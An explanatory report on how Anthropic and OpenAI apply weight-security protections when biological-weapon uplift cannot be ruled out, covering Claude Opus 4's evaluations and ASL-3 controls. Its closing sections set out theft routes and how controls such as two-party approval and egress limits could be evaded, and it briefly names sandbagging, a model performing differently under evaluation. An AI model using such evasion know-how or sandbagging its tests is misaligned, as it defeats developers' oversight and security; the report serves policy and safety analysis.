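# Activating weight-security standards as a precaution when dangerous AI capability cannot be ruled out

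## Capability thresholds and the protection of model weights

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks. In these documents, they name abilities that would make a model dangerous, called capability thresholds, and commit to protections for any model that has them. The most important threshold here is the ability to help a person with modest scientific training make a known biological weapon. The protections include measures against theft of the model itself, and the anti-theft measures that a framework requires at a given level of capability make up its weight-security standard.

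In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, applied their stricter protections to models that nobody had shown to cross the biological threshold. The companies did so because their tests could no longer clearly rule it out. Applying a threshold's protections under this uncertainty is called precautionary activation. Anthropic did it first, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The value of precautionary activation depends on what a thief could do with a copy of the model and on what each company had promised to do if its tests were inconclusive.

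### What a thief of weights gains

A language model is a fairly short program attached to a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) explained that this file needs guarding because a thief could run the model without paying for its training. Estimates cited by RAND put that expense at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model also takes computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly;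 the press reports it cited concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy of the weights retains this training, but whoever holds the weights can remove the refusals at very little cost compared with training a model. An earlier finding by Jain and colleagues, cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why: fine-tuning (a small amount of further training) rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and they readily come back. If a model has learned dangerous material and is later trained to decline questions about it, the wrapper is its only safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering such material out of the training data from the start gave openly released models safeguards that resist tampering. A footnote in Anthropic's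 safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), cites "the likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning" as the reason a model might be unable to pass the company's misuse tests once its weights were public.

Someone who steals a model's weights and runs them on other machines avoids the developer's other defences, which run on systems the developer controls. These defences include classifiers, which are separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and logs that let staff spot a suspicious customer and close the account. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, connects this point to how a model would help someone make a weapon. The help that worried the company's experts comes through many exchanges over a long project, and a stolen copy can be used for an unlimited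 time without monitoring.

### Deployment safeguards and weight security

Deployment safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers and account bans limit misuse through the developer's own service, while weight security protects the model file from theft. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers in tests still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A developer who notices such a breach can patch the gap and ban the account, but nobody can recall a stolen file once others have copied it.

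Stealing a model's weights is also much harder than misusing an account. In the change log of its 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that its weapons scenarios involve many people having access to an unguarded model, which would more probably result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting technique that reliably defeats a model's restrictions) than from theft. The case for weight security therefore depends more on theft being permanent than on it being likely.

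How much security a model's weights need depends on who is trying to get them, and RAND developed a scale for this that is still in use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and military takeover, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the security needed to hold off the attacker class of the same rank. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as a defence against amateurs, SL3 as a defence against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 as a defence against a state that has made the developer a priority target. Companies do not disclose their levels, but the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. SL5 is far enough off that the first revision of an *SL5 Standard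 for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what the weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the lower levels are better supported.

### What a test can establish

Thresholds for biological weapons concern uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and Anthropic and OpenAI each chose one in the past. Anthropic compares an attacker who has the model with one who has the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because, against a moving baseline, each new model would seem to add little to what the previous one already provided. Neither company put a number on the size of the effect. Anthropic wrote of "significantly" helping and OpenAI of "meaningful" assistance, which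 leaves unclear whether a model must enable one novice in a thousand to make a weapon or one in two.

Testers have to remove a model's refusals before they can measure its abilities, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer. They use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Anthropic explained that testers should "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities", so they measure roughly the abilities a thief would have. OpenAI likewise calls for a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and for extra training during the test if it plans to release the weights.

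Developers cannot ethically let novices try to build a weapon, so they use stand-in tests, such as written questions about laboratory problems or long sessions in which experts probe the model. A model that cannot answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to talk a novice through one, so a low score lets the developer conclude that the model is clearly below the threshold (a rule-out). A high score proves less, because a person may have excellent instructions and still fail in the laboratory. To conclude that the model has reached the threshold (a rule-in), the developer wants evidence of what people manage to do with the model's help, and such studies are slow and expensive. Anthropic observed that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status.

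A model falls between the two conclusions when it has passed the easy tests but nobody has finished the hard ones. This gap is partly deliberate. Anthropic describes evaluations in its glossary as tests "intended to trigger before a model actually reaches a dangerous capability", so a triggered evaluation shows only that the model is no longer clearly below the capability threshold.

Test results also err toward understating what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release. A lower bound can support a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, but ruling one out requires an upper bound, which must allow for whatever the testers missed. Anthropic's original 2023 policy specified a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced that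 figure with informal forecasts, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect on 14 May 2025 sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). (A rewritten version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026.) Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models had operated under ASL-2, whose security standard should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 has a deployment standard and a security standard. The CBRN-3 threshold, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, calls for both.

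Anthropic defines this threshold slightly differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, it is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons "and deploy" them. In the appendix, it is help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them, so a model could meet the threshold by assisting with a single stage. The imagined attacker in the appendix has funding and up to a year to spend but starts without specialised expertise. Anthropic added that the comparison with 2023 "is hard to make in practice".

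The ASL-3 security standard covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets without singling out Anthropic. It excludes states that target the company specifically and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. This is roughly equivalent to SL3 on RAND's scale against outsiders and a lower level against insiders.

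The burden of proof falls on the claim that a model is safe enough for ASL-2. Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements, such as better prompting, that a moderately resourced group could add later. The case has four parts:

- a map of the most likely and most consequential routes to harm
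- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills
- an attempt to draw those skills out with the resources a realistic attacker would have
- an informal forecast of how much scores will rise before the next full round of tests

Anthropic also leaves a margin in case somebody steals the model in the months after testing and improves it. If the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, it commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It must then upgrade to ASL-3 and check that the model does not need ASL-4. For weapons, the ASL-4 check concerns CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes.

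As worded, the policy requires precaution, but Anthropic's own descriptions vary on whether it is required or optional. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw a substantial period in which it would be "unable to rule out the risk to our satisfaction" and would "choose" to implement the safeguards. When it announced the protections for Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it was "required" to apply the higher standard to a model not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold, and a few paragraphs later that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". These statements are consistent if the company may upgrade voluntarily before it completes its assessment, and must upgrade if the completed assessment fails to show that the model is far enough below the threshold.

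The word "satisfaction" leaves a good deal of discretion to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the case is good enough. Before proceeding with a release, they share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

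If Anthropic cannot meet the ASL-3 security standard at once, its written policy requires interim measures that give the same assurance, such as an isolated network for the weights. If it cannot put such measures in place, it must delete the weights. It must also pause training any model of comparable or greater capability until it meets the security standard, whereas an unmet deployment standard does not by itself require a pause in training.

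### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 has two capability levels, High and Critical. The company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented pathways. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

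OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) assistance "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". It rates a model Critical if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to tools, it can make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human intervention. These thresholds exclude nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI puts in a category for further research, so its High level is narrower than Anthropic's CBRN-3.

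A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it to outside users. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not yet specified what a Critical standard would contain, and it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had. For the High standard, it listed practices including strict limits on who can access a model, layered defences and independent audits. Unlike Anthropic, it did not name the attackers these practices must stop, so readers cannot place the standard on RAND's scale.

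OpenAI handles uncertainty differently from Anthropic. A finding that a model has reached a threshold "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews the test results and can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The framework has no rule for an inconclusive deep dive. Its closest provision is a promise to "start to work on safeguards" when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". This commits OpenAI to prepare safeguards, but on the text alone, it could do so and still release the model under ordinary protections.

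Other parts of the framework are more firmly precautionary. Models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability need additional safeguards during development, before anyone has confirmed the forecast. OpenAI also lists a conservative upper bound on a model's true scores as one possible response to sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real use. The framework has no equivalent for ordinary uncertainty about the High biological threshold, where it permits precautionary activation but does not require it.

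In such a case, the SAG makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

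## Claude Opus 4, May 2025: the tests that could not exclude biological uplift

Anthropic decided to launch its "next, most advanced model" under the stronger ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It had released its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the ordinary ASL-2 protections because it judged that model "sufficiently far below" the CBRN-3 threshold. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on stand-in tests for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected a model near or past the threshold soon.

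Anthropic said it wanted the protections working before its policy required them, and that it wanted to start early because it expected to revise the first version. As a trial run, it used its new classifiers to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet and offered outside researchers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks.

The new generation consisted of Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the safety tests were mainly meant to rule out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not prioritize ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4, presumably because it had already decided to protect its top model. Its statement that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4 therefore reflected where it had put its effort as well as what it had found.

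The Frontier Red Team ran the tests, and a second group, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised its report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision. The testers examined several versions of each model from different points in training, including helpful-only ones. To be conservative, Anthropic included all their scores in its final internal report. Nearly all of the published evidence concerns biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It does not publish the results of the nuclear and radiological tests it runs with the US National Nuclear Security Administration.

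### The acquisition-planning trial

Anthropic came closest to testing the scenario it feared when it had people draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It recruited 8 to 10 participants per group through two outside firms and gave them up to two days. The control group could use basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards, with access to its extended reasoning mode and research tools. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

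The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each model group's average by the control group's, which gave 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. (The rounded averages give 1.68 and 2.52.) In the previous round of testing, 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was 1.53× under Deloitte's updated rubric.

Anthropic concluded from its own threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and that one of 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, which is below the lower threshold, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". In practice, then, the company wanted a margin below 2.8×, but the card does not specify how large it had to be.

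Every participant's plan had critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) reports that the groups with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer such failures than the control group. Opus 4 therefore made novices' plans much better, but none of the plans was sound. These results do not show how much a better plan would help in a laboratory. Anthropic's only laboratory result so far, from a 2024 pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols, showed no uplift.

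Few developers had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### How far the true uplift could lie from 2.53×

The ratio of two small groups' average scores is sensitive to chance, especially in the lower average. The Opus 4 group averaged 63% and the control group 25%. The ratio would have reached 2.8× if the Opus 4 average had been seven points higher, at 70%, or if the control average had been 2.5 points lower, at 22.5%. In a control group of nine, one participant scoring 23 points lower could have caused that drop.

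How wide the uncertainty is depends on what "± 13%" means, and the section on the trial does not define it. The figure could be any of the following:

- the standard deviation, or how widely individual participants' scores varied
- a 95% margin of error on the group's average
- the standard error of that average, which is about half of a 95% margin

Each reading implies a standard error for the two averages. The relative error of their ratio is then approximately

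√[(standard error of Opus 4 average ÷ 63)² + (standard error of control average ÷ 25)²]

The 95% range runs from 2.52 divided by a factor to 2.52 multiplied by it, where the factor is e raised to 1.96 times the relative error. If ± 13% is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error of each average is 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points. The relative error is then 0.19, the factor is 1.44, and the range is 1.7× to 3.6×. The table gives the results for all three readings, with the same calculation for Sonnet 4.

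| Meaning of the "±" figure | Standard error of the Opus 4 and control averages | 95% range, Opus 4 | 95% range, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 4.3 points | 1.7× to 3.6× | 1.1× to 2.5× |
| 95% margin of error | 6.6 points | 1.4× to 4.4× | 0.9× to 3.0× |
| Standard error | 13 points | 0.8× to 7.5× | 0.5× to 5.3× |

The card somewhat supports the margin-of-error reading. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to harmful requests 98.43% (± 0.30%) of the time, and it discusses such figures in terms of a "margin of error". The ± 0.30% cannot be a standard deviation, because pass-or-fail results averaging 98% have a standard deviation of about 12 points. This is weak evidence about the trial, since different teams may have used the ± sign differently.

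The standard-error reading is hard to believe because it implies that individual scores in the control group had a standard deviation of about 39 points around an average of 25%. If scores ran from 0 to 100%, nearly everyone would have had to score near 0% or near 100%.

Opus 4's range includes 2.8× under every reading. If sampling error were the only uncertainty and we had no prior view of the answer, the chance that its true uplift exceeded 2.8× would be about 29% on the standard-deviation reading and 36% on the margin-of-error reading. For Sonnet 4, the chances would be below 1% and about 4%. These numbers don't account for other sources of error, such as inconsistent grading or participants who differ from real attackers. Even so, they support Anthropic's treatment of the two models, because a company that must show a model is below a threshold cannot do so when there is about a one-in-three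 chance that it is above.

### The unreachable line at 5×

Critics soon noticed that the upper line, a 5× uplift, might be impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, so if scores stop at 100%, the highest possible uplift was 4×. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that the card does not specify the range of possible scores. Nobody outside the company could therefore check whether scores above 100% were possible, which would make the line reachable.

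Anthropic had also stated the upper line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the model group's score. This matches the 5× line, because at 5× the difference is four-fifths of the model group's score. The more natural definition, a difference of 80 percentage points, would require a score of 105%, which is also impossible.

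Anthropic staff replied that the company measures uplift in several ways and knew that this metric behaves oddly near its ceiling, which concedes the arithmetic. If scores stop at 100%, the trial could never have shown that Opus 4 posed significant additional risk by Anthropic's own definition, however much the model helped. It could only place the model in the acceptable range or leave the question unresolved.

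The objection matters less for the decision itself, which depended on the lower threshold of 2.8×. Reaching that threshold required a score of 70%, which was attainable, and Opus 4 came within seven points of it. But a ratio can support a rule-out only when the control group scores low. If the control group in a future trial scored 36% or more, even a perfect score with the model would give an uplift below 2.8×, and the model would pass however capable it was.

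### Red-teaming, virology and knowledge tests

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also spent three days questioning the models, with and without their safeguards. Anthropic asked them whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, but set no numerical threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic reports, they noted "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the process of acquiring a weapon. The model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told the company that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

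The clearest numerical warning came from two long-form virology tasks that Anthropic developed with Deloitte and two biosecurity organisations, SecureBio and Signature Science. In each task, the model had to work through the process of obtaining a different biological agent, including designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. It succeeded only if it completed every part accurately.

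Anthropic planned to count a score below 50% as a rule-out and a score above 80% as a rule-in, and to do additional evaluation if a score fell in between. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above the rule-in threshold, and 72% on the second, in the middle range. Anthropic wrote only that these results increased its "level of concern". It did not explain why the first score did not lead to a rule-in. It may have wanted both scores above 80%, or confirmation from the trial with human participants.

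Both virology scores allow five attempts. The card labels the first "max of 5", meaning the best of five tries, and the second "pass@5", which usually means the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds. These measures are useful for ruling a capability out, since a model that fails even with five tries is probably incapable. They are weaker evidence for ruling it in, because a novice may not be able to tell which of five answers is correct. Anthropic made the same argument about another test, a set of "creative biology" questions. It relied on Opus 4's average score of 0.45 rather than the 0.81 for its best of 30 attempts, because an attacker could not verify which answers were right.

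The remaining tests gave mixed results. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions combine text and images, gives credit only if a model selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts average 22.1%. Anthropic used that average as its threshold for ruling out dangerous capability, and it called the test saturated because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded it. Ho and Berg objected that the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, far from perfect. They are right that the test could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but it could no longer show that a model was below Anthropic's threshold.

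Opus 4 scored well below Anthropic's threshold on 33 questions about biological weapons that Deloitte's staff had written. Anthropic had collected answers from novices, people with relevant degrees and experts with doctorates, and set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or 27 of them. Opus 4 did so on 17, one fewer than 3.7 Sonnet. If this was a rule-out test, as most of Anthropic's were, this score alone should have ruled out ASL-3 for Opus 4. Anthropic gave it little weight because the human graders' scores varied too much to be reliable.

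Opus 4 also fell short of Anthropic's thresholds on two other tests. The first used four sets of questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of biological research skills. The threshold required reaching the human baseline on all four sets, but Opus 4 reached or beat it on three and fell substantially below it on reading scientific figures. In the second test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and also get past DNA manufacturers' screening. Every Claude model could produce designs that met one requirement or the other, but none produced a design that met both.

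No single threshold determined the decision on Opus 4. The model scored below the acceptable limit in the trial, above the rule-in threshold on one virology task, and far below the threshold on the knowledge questions. Anthropic reported improved knowledge in specific areas, better use of tools and "mixed performance" on dangerous knowledge, and concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Ho and Berg largely agreed, though they found no strong evidence that such models could enable amateurs to make a weapon.

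The required check for ASL-4, the level that covers helping state weapons programmes, also gave mixed evidence. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model scored clearly below the rule-out threshold. On the other two, many answers scored above it, though Anthropic found that models could score highly on some of the tasks by looking up or recalling published work instead of doing the analysis. An outside expert who questioned Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as a helpful-only version of 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic said it could confidently rule out ASL-4, largely because Opus 4 had not improved much on 3.7 Sonnet.

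### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day under the ordinary protections. In the trial, its results were closer to 3.7 Sonnet's than to Opus 4's, but its virology results were inconclusive.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
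| Virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Rule-out below 50%; rule-in above 80% | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | More than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four sets | Near human level on three | At or above human level on three |

Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic's scheme required more evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold", but the policy requires evidence that a model is far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, and a score in this range does not provide it. In its separate report on the new protections, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635 on a test where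 the limit for a rule-out was 0.5.

The trial and the red-teaming do separate the two models. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70× was far enough below 2.8× that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to 3.7 Sonnet, clearly less capable than Opus 4, and not improved enough to increase harm. If the trial and the red-teaming count as the additional evaluation required after the virology scores, the decision follows Anthropic's scheme, but the card does not state this connection. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likewise criticizes developers generally for seldom explaining why test results that look strong indicate that a model is safe.

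The trial result for Sonnet 4 also has a weakness, because participants used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic described as "likely less capable" than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision, and the size of the gap supports this expectation. To reach 2.8×, the Sonnet 4 group would have had to score 70% instead of 42%, a gain of 28 points. The Opus 4 group scored only 21 points higher than the Sonnet 4 group.

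The comparison with 3.7 Sonnet has a different limitation. Anthropic had already judged that model safe enough for ASL-2, so a new model with similar scores seems safe enough too. But if the company repeats this argument with each release, a series of small improvements could carry its models past the threshold without any one improvement standing out. Anthropic called this a "frog-boiling effect" in its discussion of the creative biology questions. For Sonnet 4, the fixed line at 2.8× guards against it because the line does not move when a new model comes out. The virology tasks also had a fixed line, at 50%, which Sonnet 4 had crossed.

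The two models also had different defaults. Anthropic had committed in advance to protecting its most advanced model, so Opus 4 would get ASL-3 protections unless the company changed its mind. Sonnet 4 would stay at ASL-2 unless its test results justified moving it. Sonnet 4's middle-zone scores did not move it to ASL-3, but a model in Opus 4's position would have kept its planned protections with the same scores.

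### Kaplan's explanation

Perrigo's TIME article from the day of the launch, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, reported how Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision. Kaplan said the worry was that a novice terrorist, "someone like Timothy McVeigh", the Oklahoma City bomber, could make a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. If the company was unsure whether it could rule this out, it wanted to "bias towards caution" and work under ASL-3. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he said, but it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

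Kaplan's reasoning was partly about the size of the possible harm. He told Perrigo that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. Given that difference, even a modest chance that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold could justify extra safeguards and stronger controls on its weights.

Kaplan went further than the published tests in describing what the model might do. He said that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. In the card, Anthropic mentions a probabilistic model that it uses to estimate real-world uplift from test results, but does not report the model's estimates. The published trial measured written plans, all of which contained critical failures.

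Kaplan also told Perrigo that Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model did not need the stricter standard. Anthropic had not done so by September 2025, when it still described the protections as precautionary and said that only the Opus 4 family had them.

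## Claude Opus 4: the weight-security measures that were switched on

Anthropic announced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Work on the security half had begun by October 2024, when Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls and said that many were already in place. By launch, it had added more than 100 controls to those it used under ASL-2. Most of them are ordinary practice at security-conscious companies, and only one, a limit on outbound data, exploits a peculiarity of model weights.

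### What the standard requires

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but lets the company choose how. Until October 2024, the policy listed particular technical and operational measures. Anthropic replaced them with this general goal so that it could adapt its defences as it learned more. The drawback is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must judge whether the company is "highly protected", and an auditor can't check that judgement as mechanically as a listed measure.

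To reach that judgement, the company has to meet four criteria:

- a model of the threats, covering who might attack, what they want and how they might get it
- controls in line with recognised security frameworks, including RAND's report on protecting weights
- plans for auditing both the design of the security programme and how well it works
- documentation that the same criteria hold wherever a partner hosts the model

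The second criterion includes an expectation that 5–10% of employees will work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. The third criterion requires only plans to audit, so Anthropic could satisfy it at launch without having completed an audit of the finished controls. Outside auditors had already examined an early design and suggested important improvements.

The standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, "basic" insiders and untargeted state attacks. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, "sophisticated" insiders, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit software flaws nobody else knows about.

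Anthropic leaves the strongest outside attackers out of scope because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That is plausible for biological weapons, since a state programme can hire its own virologists. But a state that stole the weights could also lose them or pass them on, and a copy could then reach a terrorist group that Anthropic does aim to stop.

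### The controls in the order a thief would meet them

Anthropic identified six routes of attack. Four are ways to gain access: through employees' devices, the outside software Anthropic depends on, its offices and staff, and its cloud servers. The fifth is privilege escalation, in which an intruder with limited access gains more, and the sixth is getting the data out. Most thefts would combine several routes, and the main controls act at different stages of an attack.

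If a criminal group sends an employee a file containing malware, binary allowlisting helps stop it by letting Anthropic's computers run only approved programs. Together with software that monitors for suspicious behaviour, allowlisting blocks what the company calls "less sophisticated malware". A more skilled intruder might avoid installing anything and misuse an approved program, or trick the employee into giving up a password.

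An intruder with a stolen password would still face two-party control. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. These requirements make a single hijacked account less likely to expose the weights. The size of the reduction depends on how carefully the second person reads each request, and it is hard to keep reading carefully when nearly all requests are legitimate.

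An intruder could try to get around the approval system by altering the software that enforces it. For code repositories containing weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change and additional reviews for some changes, and it makes a specific team responsible for the critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the process doesn't slow engineers down much.

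Other controls are meant to detect intruders who get past these. Anthropic collects security logs centrally, generates automatic alerts for unusual activity and sets traps for attackers. In its October 2024 plan, the traps included fake model weights, which no employee would have a legitimate reason to open.

The controls had gaps at launch, and Anthropic's list of further work began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Exceptions are normal in a large security programme, but their number and location matter. For example, a two-party rule offers little protection if it has a forgotten exception on a server holding the weights and an intruder finds that server.

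### How an outbound limit slows a theft

Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights of a large model take up so much space, these egress bandwidth controls are meant to make them slow to steal. The October 2024 plan did not include the controls. Anthropic called them experimental and, at launch, "preliminary".

The time a thief needs to steal the weights is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. Anthropic discloses neither the size of Opus 4 nor its bandwidth limits, so the figures here are illustrative. A model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 megabits per second, copying it would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

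A thief could first shrink the file by rounding each weight to half a byte, which cuts the time by three-quarters. The model usually loses some quality but remains usable.

| Illustrative outbound rate | Full file, 2 terabytes | Rounded file, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a fast connection with no real limit) | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
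| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

The limit gives defenders more time, which helps only if they notice the copying before it finishes. If they need a week to notice, the rate has to stay below the file size divided by seven days, or about 26 megabits per second for the full file and under 7 for the rounded one. A cautious thief would use only part of the allowance, to blend in with normal traffic. Using a tenth of it would make the theft ten times slower but also harder to spot.

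A company has to set the limit high enough to send customers their answers. A service that sent out a million words a second would need nearly 50 megabits per second for the text alone, more than the 26 megabits per second in the example. Such a company would have to limit each machine or route separately instead of relying on one total, and a thief who controlled ten routes could copy ten times as fast as through one. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

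Anthropic wrote that "over time" it expected rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised a large part of its systems. The May 2025 limits were therefore not yet that low. The company reported that setting them had a more immediate benefit, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect intruders. It also regarded the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, in case that became necessary.

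### The change to the insider requirement

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the group of insiders the standard had to protect against. According to the policy's change log, the update "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote" on its public updates page.

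In the footnote, "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill. Anyone who has access to systems that process model weights, or can request it, is a sophisticated insider, and every other employee is a basic one. A skilled hacker in the finance department could therefore be a basic insider, while a junior engineer who can request access is a sophisticated one. The old wording covered that engineer unless a state had recruited them and they were highly sophisticated. The new wording doesn't cover the engineer, even when they act alone for money.

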